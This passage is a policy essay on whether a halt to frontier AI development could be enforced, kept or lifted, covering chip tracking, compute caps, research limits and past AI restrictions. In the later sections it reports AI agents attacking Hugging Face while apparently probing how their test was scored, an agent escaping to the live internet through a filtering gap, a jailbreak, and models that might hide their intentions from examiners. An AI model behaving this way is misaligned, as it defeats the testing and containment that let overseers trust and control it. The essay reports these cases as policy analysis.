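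This case weakens the longer a halt lasts, and a durable halt would last at least forty times as long as a three-month lead. Chinese developers would soon reach the level at which the Americans had stopped, and would then have to make their own discoveries. They would probably move more slowly, but they already do original research. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its method for training a reasoning model in January 2025, and developers elsewhere built on it. Nobody knows how much China would slow down, so an American president who relied on a slowdown would be risking the country's security.

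### Where the work could go

Developers might also leave a country that imposed a halt. The United Arab Emirates is the most obvious destination, since American and Emirati companies announced plans in 2025 for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus would have more than twice OpenAI's total capacity at the end of that year. Saudi Arabia is also building data centres, and France, Britain, Japan and South Korea have skilled researchers and governments that want an AI industry.

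Britain's experience during the Industrial Revolution shows how hard it is to keep a valuable technology inside one country. Britain restricted the emigration of some skilled workers from 1718 and banned exports of textile machinery from 1774, later adding tools for making iron and steel. Anyone who recruited a craftsman to work abroad risked a £500 fine and a year in prison. The government adopted these controls to protect an industrial lead, not in response to public backlash.

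Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports, but people took their knowledge of the designs abroad. Samuel Slater, who had learned to run cotton-spinning machines in Derbyshire, sailed for America in 1789 without telling the authorities his trade. By the end of 1790 he had a water-powered spinning mill running in Rhode Island. William Cockerill was building wool machinery in what is now Belgium by about 1800. Others smuggled out machines in pieces. By the 1820s perhaps 2,000 skilled British workers were on the Continent, and Parliament lifted the emigration ban in 1824. It began licensing machinery exports the next year and ended the remaining restrictions in 1843, by which time British machine makers were complaining that the law mainly protected their foreign competitors.

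The bans probably delayed the spread of the machines by some years, because drawings were of little use without someone who knew how to build and run the machines. But British mills kept improving their machines, so there were always new designs to steal. If America halted, it would stop producing new secrets, though the old ones would still be valuable.

Modern governments can also enforce rules on their citizens abroad more effectively than Georgian customs officers could. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence, and many Americans soon left their jobs there. A similar rule could bar American researchers from frontier work anywhere, but it would not bind foreigners. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that in 2022 people who had come from China made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions,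 slightly more than Americans did.

A company could move its staff abroad more easily than its chips. The Gulf campuses need American-designed processors, which require export licences, so the US government could stop a company from rebuilding in Abu Dhabi by refusing the licences. The same threat would also matter in France or Japan. It would be much less effective in China, which makes its own AI chips, though they are worse and scarcer. Relocation to friendly countries is therefore a smaller problem than China, provided the US is willing to quarrel with its allies.

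### Giving away the bargaining chip

An American halt would also weaken the United States in negotiations. China would already be continuing alone, the outcome it most prefers in the original table, so it would have little reason to sign an agreement that changed that.

Threats could replace the lost bargaining power. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher describe a world in which states slow their rivals' AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. (Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and this is not the Barnett who forecast an indefinite pause.) They think this would be stable only while each side could see and damage the other's projects, and they rate the risk of war as high. They would rather governments first built the means to stop AI development together, so that leaders could call a halt when they wanted one.

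The United States could make its halt conditional. It could stop for a few months and extend the halt only if China also stopped and let outsiders verify it. That would risk little more than the current American lead, and Beijing would have something to lose by refusing. But American companies would have a reason to hope Beijing refused, since they could then resume development.

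## Could a halt be enforced for decades as training gets cheaper?

Inspectors checking a halt would start by looking for chips, because making, shipping, powering and cooling them is harder to hide than sending a model or a training method across a border. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a limit on computation that was strict at first could become too loose within ten years.

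### Why hardware is the easiest part to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was an early, full argument for governing AI through its chips. In a later brief, scientific advisers to the UN (2025) gave four reasons to focus on computing power. Frontier training requires it, and the amount used has doubled about every six months for a decade. Large amounts of it are detectable because they fill buildings. Governments can keep people from using it, which they can't do with a published algorithm. They can also measure it, so a law can set a numerical limit.

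Few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday (2026) also point to severe bottlenecks in the chip supply chain in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), inspectors could hold factories to a maximum output or to approved designs, and could confirm a shutdown from satellite images and electricity use.

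Large data centres are also hard to hide. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (Nvidia chips released in 2022) draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones.

### What the proposals would restrict

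The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has written the most detailed draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover runs well below today's frontier.

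Under the treaty, anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have constant physical access to these chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips elsewhere, and officials would track new chips from the factory. Customers could still use existing models. Countries could punish violators with sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt forbidden projects by other means.

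The proposed "compute pause button" relies more on controls inside the chips, which could include built-in limits on computation and licences that a chip needs in order to keep working. It would also ban training above 10^25 operations and cap chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found no measures in this one for detecting hidden data centres. Two others, including Aguirre's, would ban training above 10^27 operations. Across all the proposals, the strictest and loosest caps differ by a factor of a thousand, largely because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

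In a 2026 paper written with a team of 26 researchers, Krueger proposes a "hardwired pause", which would replace training chips with ones that only run approved models. Inspectors would have much less to do, because nobody could use the new chips for frontier training.

Taalas, a start-up, already makes something like these chips. It builds a single model permanently into each chip, which makes the model run very fast. In August, AMD, a large chipmaker, agreed to buy the company. The commercial drawback is that each new model requires a new chip, and leading models change every few months (Nexithon Technologies, *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet*, 2026). A halt would remove most of that drawback, because the models would stop changing.

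However, the model in Taalas's first chip, Llama 3.1 8B, is tiny compared with frontier models. The hardwired pause would also need chips that a determined government could not convert for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips, which run models but don't train them, as moderately feasible within one to four years. It warns that owners could probably convert some inference chips now on sale for training, so future chips would have to be designed to train poorly.

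Monitoring ordinary chips also has gaps. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a small group of engineers is working on the technology a slowdown would need. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods cautions that existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a well-resourced state. If monitoring failed, governments could switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. But then nobody could run existing models on those chips, which would give hospitals and software firms a reason to oppose the halt.

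### Could governments find the chips already sold?

Krueger reports that, by his team's analysis, more than 99.9 percent of existing chips "could be located and governed". He is describing what governments could achieve, and public records account for a much smaller share. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 78 percent, to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, about fifty times as many as Krueger's figure allows.

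Governments could do much better than researchers, because they can require sellers to disclose their records and owners to declare what they hold. To reach 99.9 percent, though, they would need nearly complete sales records, very little smuggling, and access to military sites. *The Closing Window* warns that states may refuse that access or stockpile chips if they expect a ban.

Even if the estimate is right, about 20,000 chips would be missing, or 0.1 percent of 20.2 million. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, a reasonable figure for an H100, those chips together could reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 operations in about a day and a half. Reaching 10^27 would take them almost four years. This is a worst case, because the missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners. Even so, 99.9 percent is enough to enforce a high cap but may not be enough for a low one.

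### How a fixed cap weakens

Suppose a model with a given level of capability takes *C*₀ operations to train today, and better algorithms and data halve that number every *h* months. After *t* months, it takes

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If the halving time *h* is nine months, the compute needed halves about 13.3 times in ten years, falling roughly 10,000-fold. Matthew Barnett used that halving time in 2023, taking it from a computer vision study whose estimate was very uncertain. *The Closing Window* cites more recent estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

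| Estimate | Halving time | Fall over ten years | Time until a model that takes 10^27 operations today needs only 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | About 10,000-fold | 7.5 years |
| 3 times a year | 7.6 months | About 59,000-fold | 6.3 years |
| 60 times a year | 2 months | About 6 × 10^17-fold | 1.7 years |

The fastest rate cannot last a decade, because by the end a phone could train today's frontier model in under a second. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today could be trained legally under the draft treaty's cap in a little over seven years. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives another reason to worry about a fixed cap. Barnett reasoned from a rough estimate of the human brain's computation that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which is exactly the treaty's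 limit.

Governments could lower the cap as training became more efficient, and the draft treaty lets them, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. If training efficiency tripled each year, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in a little over six years. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, about the size of a 100-chip site. The smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings from outside. Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites, which would require an even lower size limit.

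The limit of 16 chips outside monitored facilities would have to shrink as well. At the same rate, it would reach a single chip after two and a half years.

### What stopping research or chip production would change

These figures assume that research continues at its recent pace. The next table shows how much a training run that costs $500 million today might cost in ten years if governments restricted research, chip production or both throughout that time. It uses the slower of the recent estimates of research progress, a factor of 3 each year. It also uses the middle of Barnett's range for the price of computation, which would halve every two and a half years if factories kept producing and improving chips.

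| What continues during the halt | Compute needed falls | Price of computation falls | Cost after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and chip production | 59,000-fold | 16-fold | About $530 |
| Research, but no chip production | 59,000-fold | Not at all | About $8,500 |
| Research at a quarter of its speed, and chip production | 16-fold | 16-fold | About $2 million |
| Research at a quarter of its speed, but no chip production | 16-fold | Not at all | About $32 million |
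| Neither | Not at all | Not at all | $500 million |

Slowing research does far more than closing factories to keep training expensive. But closing factories also slows research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that quadrupling the compute available for research only doubles its speed. By that rule, governments would have to take away fifteen-sixteenths of researchers' compute to slow them to a quarter of their present pace. Even if the rule is wrong, progress during a halt would almost certainly be slower than in a decade when researchers had more chips every year.

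Stopping chip production would also preserve each side's time to respond to cheating, a benefit the cost table leaves out. If both sides pause but keep adding chips, either could use the extra compute to advance quickly in secret. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built an example in *Agreements Have a Clock* in which compute doubles every six months. A country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader at the start, but less than six after two years. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks, and by month 18.9 the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to month 31.8, and doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start.

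Gan's numbers are illustrative, but neither date is close to the 120 months that a durable halt requires. In his model, the agreement expires because compute grows, so a freeze on chip production would matter more than a slightly better inspection system. The freeze would also leave inspectors fewer unmonitored chips to find each year, because owners could not easily replace the ones that broke.

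MIRI considers the stronger measure of dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity for frontier AI, giving others plenty of time to intervene. But people would lose the AI they use today, and MIRI chose a treaty that lets them keep it.

### Restricting what researchers do

According to *The Closing Window*, a halt of more than a few months would probably need some limits on research. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a web page for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that preventing superintelligence for decades essentially means "stopping AI research and development entirely", because nobody knows which advance would be the dangerous one.

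The draft treaty is narrower, prohibiting research that makes general-purpose models more capable or that undermines verification, with exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, since a new algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, so a government would have trouble hiring many of the best in secret.

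Still, a few dozen researchers are much harder to find than a data centre. A state could put them in a classified programme, as the Soviet Union did with its biologists, and foreign inspectors would have no right to enter. A single idea can also make a large difference. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven when researchers introduced it in 2017, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Research limits that worked almost perfectly could still fail to stop the next idea of that size.

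Governments have restricted research before, most obviously on nuclear weapons. But nuclear weapons scientists mostly worked for the state, whereas AI researchers publish openly and work for universities and private companies around the world. Slowing algorithmic progress to a quarter of its present speed seems possible if the leading countries cooperate, but stopping it completely does not.

### Models that already exist

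A halt cannot undo the release of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, and thousands of people may have copies. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few, so limits on large data centres would not affect most users.

The draft treaty lets people keep running existing models on the grounds that they are not dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. If that is wrong, or if companies train a dangerous model before the halt begins, inspectors would have to check what people run as well as what they train. A company could not solve the problem by deleting the model, because training leaves copies on many machines and nobody has found a reliable way to prove to another government that none remain.

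AI that can do AI research would make a halt especially hard to enforce. Companies are racing to build it, and *The Closing Window* warns that it would make restrictions on human researchers far less effective. Governments could interview every leading scientist and still miss a small data centre running AI systems that do research. Smaller discoveries made there could gradually reduce the compute that everyone else needed. In the calculation above, *h* would then get shorter during the halt instead of longer.

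Inference-only chips would help only if regulators chose the approved models carefully. A model that is good at writing and debugging software is also useful for AI research, and programmers are among the most enthusiastic customers. Regulators would have to either approve a model that weakens the halt or withhold a product that many businesses already depend on. That choice becomes harder the longer companies improve their models before a halt.

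### Does a long halt require a police state?

Barnett thinks a "global police state" may be the only plausible way to sustain a halt for more than a few decades, though he calls this conclusion uncertain. He compares breaking a halt to becoming a tax haven. Governments would collect more tax if they all kept their rates high, but some countries always do better by undercutting the rest. A country that broke a halt on AI could gain much more than a tax haven does. Stopping every such country might therefore require something close to a world government, which might have to fight countries that refused to join.

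The first of his two technical points is that even if an international ban made computer hardware eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress might bring the price back down in about a decade. But that progress depends on the few factories that governments would be inspecting, so a ban could stop it too. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that secret factories will remain unable to make frontier AI chips for the next few years, and that when smaller secret factories become useful, they will still be easier to find than hidden data centres. So for hardware, controlling a few suppliers would probably be enough for years.

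The second part is stronger. Small groups can improve algorithms and publish them online, so Barnett thinks stopping them would mean policing "what is ordinarily considered free speech". MIRI accepts that if nobody stopped them, people could eventually train dangerous models on consumer computers, and says that monitoring everyone's computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked. It proposes restricting a small group of researchers now so that governments never have to monitor everyone else's computers.

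MIRI also argues that governments already have many of the powers they would need, including export controls, inspections of nuclear facilities and limits on publishing nuclear research. It thinks continuing to race is the greater threat to freedom, since a successful company might leave ten people or fewer in control of superintelligence. That could be true, but scientists forbidden to publish would still lose some of their freedom. A government might also easily widen its powers over researchers, for example by using interviews about their work to find out which of them criticise it.

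A reader of Barnett's essay objected instead that people and states would almost certainly end a halt before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett replied that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, so such rule is hardly far-fetched. He is right, but those governments did not take power to enforce a technology ban. Democracies, at least, would probably abandon a halt before they searched homes for graphics cards, so for them the objection is mainly a reason to doubt that a halt would last.

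How soon governments would face that choice depends mostly on the pace of research. If research continued at the slower recent rate, they would have to start tracking individual chips within about three years. If they slowed it to a quarter of that rate and stopped the production of training chips, they would reach the same point after about ten years. That would be long enough for a durable halt, which would require intrusive controls on chip factories, data centres and perhaps tens of thousands of researchers, but not on the general public. A halt of thirty or forty years would need much tighter control of research, and Barnett's warning becomes more persuasive with each decade.

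## If a halt began, would it be lifted or become permanent?

A government able to enforce a halt for ten years might still end it after one, or keep it long after the original danger had passed. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett describes three ways an indefinite halt could come about. Governments could ban AI development outright, keep extending a pause they had meant to be short, or write rules so strict that no developer could meet them.

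### Three routes to a lasting halt

The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence is the closest thing to an outright ban in American politics. Such a law would be hard to pass, but once passed it would also be hard for AI companies to get repealed. Passage and repeal each require both houses of Congress and usually the president, and 41 senators can normally block a bill.

But a president can weaken a law without repealing it. In 2024 large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to bar TikTok from American app stores unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. The app was unavailable for less than a day in January 2025. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and kept renewing the reprieve until a sale went through a year later. Fewer people would demand a reprieve from an AI halt, because they would keep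 the models they already use, whereas the TikTok law threatened an app with about 170 million American users. Even so, a president who wanted to end a halt could appoint a regulator who thought that no new model was capable enough to fall under it.

Barnett's example of the second route is Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium, which became permanent. AI has a smaller example. In June 2020, during protests over police violence, Amazon barred American police from using its facial recognition software for one year to give Congress time to write rules. Congress wrote none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause indefinitely. Amazon lost little, since the police were minor customers. A pause on frontier AI that lasted until Congress acted could also continue indefinitely if Congress did nothing, but companies losing billions would press Congress much harder.

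The third route is the closest to present practice. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" under which developers share their most capable models with the government before release. Ten days later, after learning of a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards), the government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to all of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an obvious interest in arguing this, but the halt it described matches Barnett's third route. Such a halt would cover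 only releases, so developers could keep building models for their own use.

OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 models to customers the government had vetted, but said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026). Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which come from opposite sides of American politics, both conclude that developers now need permission in practice. Just Security notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement and that courts would quickly block one that had no basis in statute. That protects developers less than it seems to, because the government used its existing export control powers to stop Anthropic, which complied the same day.

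Rules like these can tighten without anyone voting for a halt. AI Impacts reports that Barnett thinks gradual tightening by existing institutions might hold AI back for fifty years. The rules can also loosen without a vote, since an official who can refuse one release can approve the next. Barnett favours licences for powerful AI systems and compulsory liability insurance, and objects only to a standard that nobody can meet.

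### Why a pause might renew itself

Barnett expects a temporary pause to be extended by default. Suppose the law lets companies resume once they prove their systems are safe. Many experts most fear an AI that hides its intentions even from people examining it closely, so good behaviour under examination proves little. Barnett doubts that anyone could meet the standard in six months, or perhaps even in decades, without a breakthrough in reading a model's internal workings. The pause would then be extended at each review because companies still lacked the proof.

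Ordinary testing doesn't solve this. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, but only if the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July are a reason to doubt that, because they seem to have been trying to learn how their test was scored. Barnett's argument works even if AI is harmless, because it requires only that regulators are unsure whether AI is safe.

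Other people would also have reasons to keep the pause going. Barnett expects workers who fear for their jobs and people who prefer things as they are to support a policy that safety researchers meant to be brief.

Barnett adds that a pause would become more frightening to end the longer it lasted. Chips and ideas would pile up while nobody could use them for training, and developers could exploit all of them at once when the pause ended. At recent rates of progress, a two-year pause would end with about 16 times the compute and methods at least nine times as efficient, so the first training run afterwards could be equivalent to one with 144 times the compute of the last run before the pause. Officials would see this jump coming, and Barnett thinks they might extend the pause again to avoid it, which would make the eventual jump even larger.

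### What evidence could be enough

Few regulators ask for proof of safety. Aviation authorities require a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flying hours. Medicines regulators approve drugs that they know will harm some patients. A reader of Barnett's essay thought a decades-long pause would be worthwhile even if it brought only a 20 percent chance of becoming 80 percent sure that AI was safe.

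A safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough, with the evidence and assumptions set out, is one way to apply a lower standard. In September, OpenAI had a safety case for its research models that assumed a model in training could not reach the live internet. On 20 September, an agent reached it through a gap in the filtering of web addresses. Because the assumption was in writing, everyone could see which part of the safety case had failed and what needed fixing.

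This works much better for securing the systems around a model than for judging the model's motives. Engineers can fix a security gap in a network, then attack the network again to test the fix. They have no comparable test of whether a model would behave well once it was powerful enough to ignore its developers. Aviation's standard also rests on a century of crashes, and learning from AI catastrophes in the same way would be unacceptable. A lower standard could therefore end a pause on models somewhat more capable than today's, but Barnett's argument remains strong for superintelligence.

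Another reader suggested that regulators could approve particular systems as experts came to trust them, while the rest stayed forbidden. Barnett replied that a moratorium normally means building none of the technology until it ends, so they disagreed partly about what the word means. Case-by-case approval would give companies a reason to produce evidence, much as contained experiments produced it for recombinant DNA, but enough approvals would end the halt without anyone announcing it.

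The restart problem depends on what the halt stops. AI Impacts expects research on training methods to slow dramatically in a long pause, as money and talent move elsewhere. If governments also stopped chip production and slowed research to a quarter of its recent speed, efficiency would grow 16-fold over ten years, which equals only about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. So the strictest halt, though the hardest to start, would be among the least alarming to end. Governments could also raise a limit on compute in small steps and examine the models at each step. Barnett thinks a very slow restart would have much the same effect as an indefinite halt, but that depends on the size of the steps.

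### How proposals say a halt should end

The best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories and outside experts would use that time to write safety protocols. Later proposals set very different kinds of conditions.

| Proposal | What would end the halt | Who would decide |
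|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | At least six months, for writing protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | Laboratories and independent experts |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Nobody named |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Possibly a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work, and controls on misuse | A council that starts with the United States and China |
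| Barnett and Scher, 2025 | "Justified confidence" that development will not cause catastrophe | Nobody named |
| Sanders and Casar bill, 2026 (the suspension only) | Federal safety rules | A new federal department |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data centre bill, 2026 | A law expressly ending the ban | Congress |
| Plan A | The year 2040 | Fixed in advance |

In the draft treaty's condition, alignment means getting AI systems to behave as people intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* leaves the details open and suggests that leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the limits. Each added condition would lengthen the halt, and some of these problems have no agreed solution even in principle.

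If lifting a halt requires scientific consensus, dissenters have a great deal of power to prolong it. AI researchers disagree widely about the danger now, and a halt might not bring them closer to agreement, since they would have no models more capable than today's to study. The Sanders and Casar suspension could instead end too easily, because a department friendly to AI companies could write weak rules within months and declare the condition met.

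The 2023 letter was also less clear than it looked. Its precedent for "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" was a principle that AI should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", a far easier test to pass. Its examples of earlier pauses were human cloning, heritable genetic changes, gain-of-function research and eugenics. Someone who wanted AI development to resume after six months could reasonably find that list worrying, since most of those restrictions never had an end date.

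Barnett and Scher expect a halt to last years, decades or even centuries, but they would permit more AI activities as understanding improved, perhaps through one cautious international project. They also ask how a halt could survive a change of government, and note that it would have to be more durable than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left after three years.

A halt might also end before any of the conditions for lifting it are met. The draft treaty acknowledges that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Suspicion of a secret project could therefore end a halt sooner than any discovery about safety, as rivalry ended the nuclear test pause that began in 1958.

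### What has happened to AI restrictions so far

Most restrictions on AI have limited who may use it or how. Only the 2023 letter and OpenAI's own pauses aimed at the training of more capable models.

| Restriction | How long it lasted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by city agencies | Since 2019 | Still in force |
| New Orleans's ban on facial recognition | 19 months, from December 2020 | Council allowed it for violent crime |
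| Virginia's ban for local police | One year, from July 2021 | Legislature replaced it with rules |
| Open letter on training, 2023 | Never began | No laboratory followed it |
| Italy's block of ChatGPT, 2023 | Four weeks | OpenAI changed its privacy and age checks |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Delayed by 16 months before they began | Standards were late and companies objected |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | 19 days | Anthropic added a safeguard |
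| OpenAI's pause of August 2026 | Two weeks for most of the affected training | OpenAI tightened security and monitoring |
| OpenAI's pause of September 2026 | 11 days | OpenAI closed the gap and tested it |

The open letter had 27,565 signatures by early May 2023. That month, Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company within months. The letter was not binding, so laboratories had little reason to stop.

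Italy's data protection authority used its legal power at the end of March 2023 to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, because it saw no legal basis for using that data in training and no check on users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the regulator published a list of required changes, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of one's data, and a question about age. The block ended quickly because the demands were few and feasible, and OpenAI met them without changing the models themselves.

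The facial recognition bans are more like the halt that campaigners want, since elected bodies passed them after public pressure. San Francisco's has lasted, although its police have sometimes asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. New Orleans loosened its ban in 2022, when murders were rising and the police said they needed the technology. A halt to frontier AI could also give way if another danger became more pressing, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a disease that a better model might help cure.

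The European Union's AI Act shows how strict rules can be weakened before they apply. Its requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due in August 2026. In July 2025, the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year delay. That November, the European Commission proposed moving the date to December 2027, mainly on the grounds that the technical standards were not ready. Negotiators agreed in May 2026. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025 and stayed in place. A ban needs no technical standards, and few European companies had wanted to do those things.

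The American order against Anthropic ended through negotiation. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also refuses harmless requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days later. Fortune (2026) reported Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, and staff and computing power for testing them. The models were back within three weeks, but the government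 gained more influence over future releases than it had before.

OpenAI's pauses come closest to a halt in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. During that time it tested its defences by attacking them and extended its monitoring, which now uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, with no start date given. OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment first but did not say how much would be enough. Barnett expects open conditions of this kind to be extended.

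The September pause had a more concrete condition for ending. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that work on the most capable models would resume once OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. Work resumed on 1 October, without live internet access for frontier training.

Rivals didn't join in. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in August its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, and observed that neither company was stopping. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national rules and for global standards on when development should slow or stop. Such standards would spare a cautious company from pausing alone, though OpenAI would presumably want them to specify when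 it could start again.

### Why a popular ban could go differently

Nearly all the short restrictions ended because the people who imposed them wanted the technology back. OpenAI makes its money from new models, the Trump administration wants America to lead in AI, and Italy's regulator was enforcing privacy law. Each could specify a fix, and a company made it within weeks. Voters who think AI is moving too fast, or who dislike the future they expect it to bring, are not asking for a specific fix that a company could make in weeks.

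The short pauses also changed very little, because researchers don't leave the field and investors don't sell data centres over two weeks. A legal halt lasting several years would make both happen, and it would create a department whose officials would take the blame for restarting too early. The same forces kept American reactors and supersonic airliners from returning. But a legal halt would also cost companies vastly more than any restriction in the table, so they would fight it much harder than Anthropic fought a 19-day order.

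Opposition to the halt would be strongest in the first few years, while developers still had their chips and staff and could promise quick results from a repeal. After that, the halt's survival would depend largely on whether Congress had to vote to renew it or to end it. Opponents could end a halt that required renewal just by blocking a vote, but if it had no expiration date, they would have to persuade a majority to accept the risk of restarting. Barnett's point about missing proof would weaken their case each time they tried.
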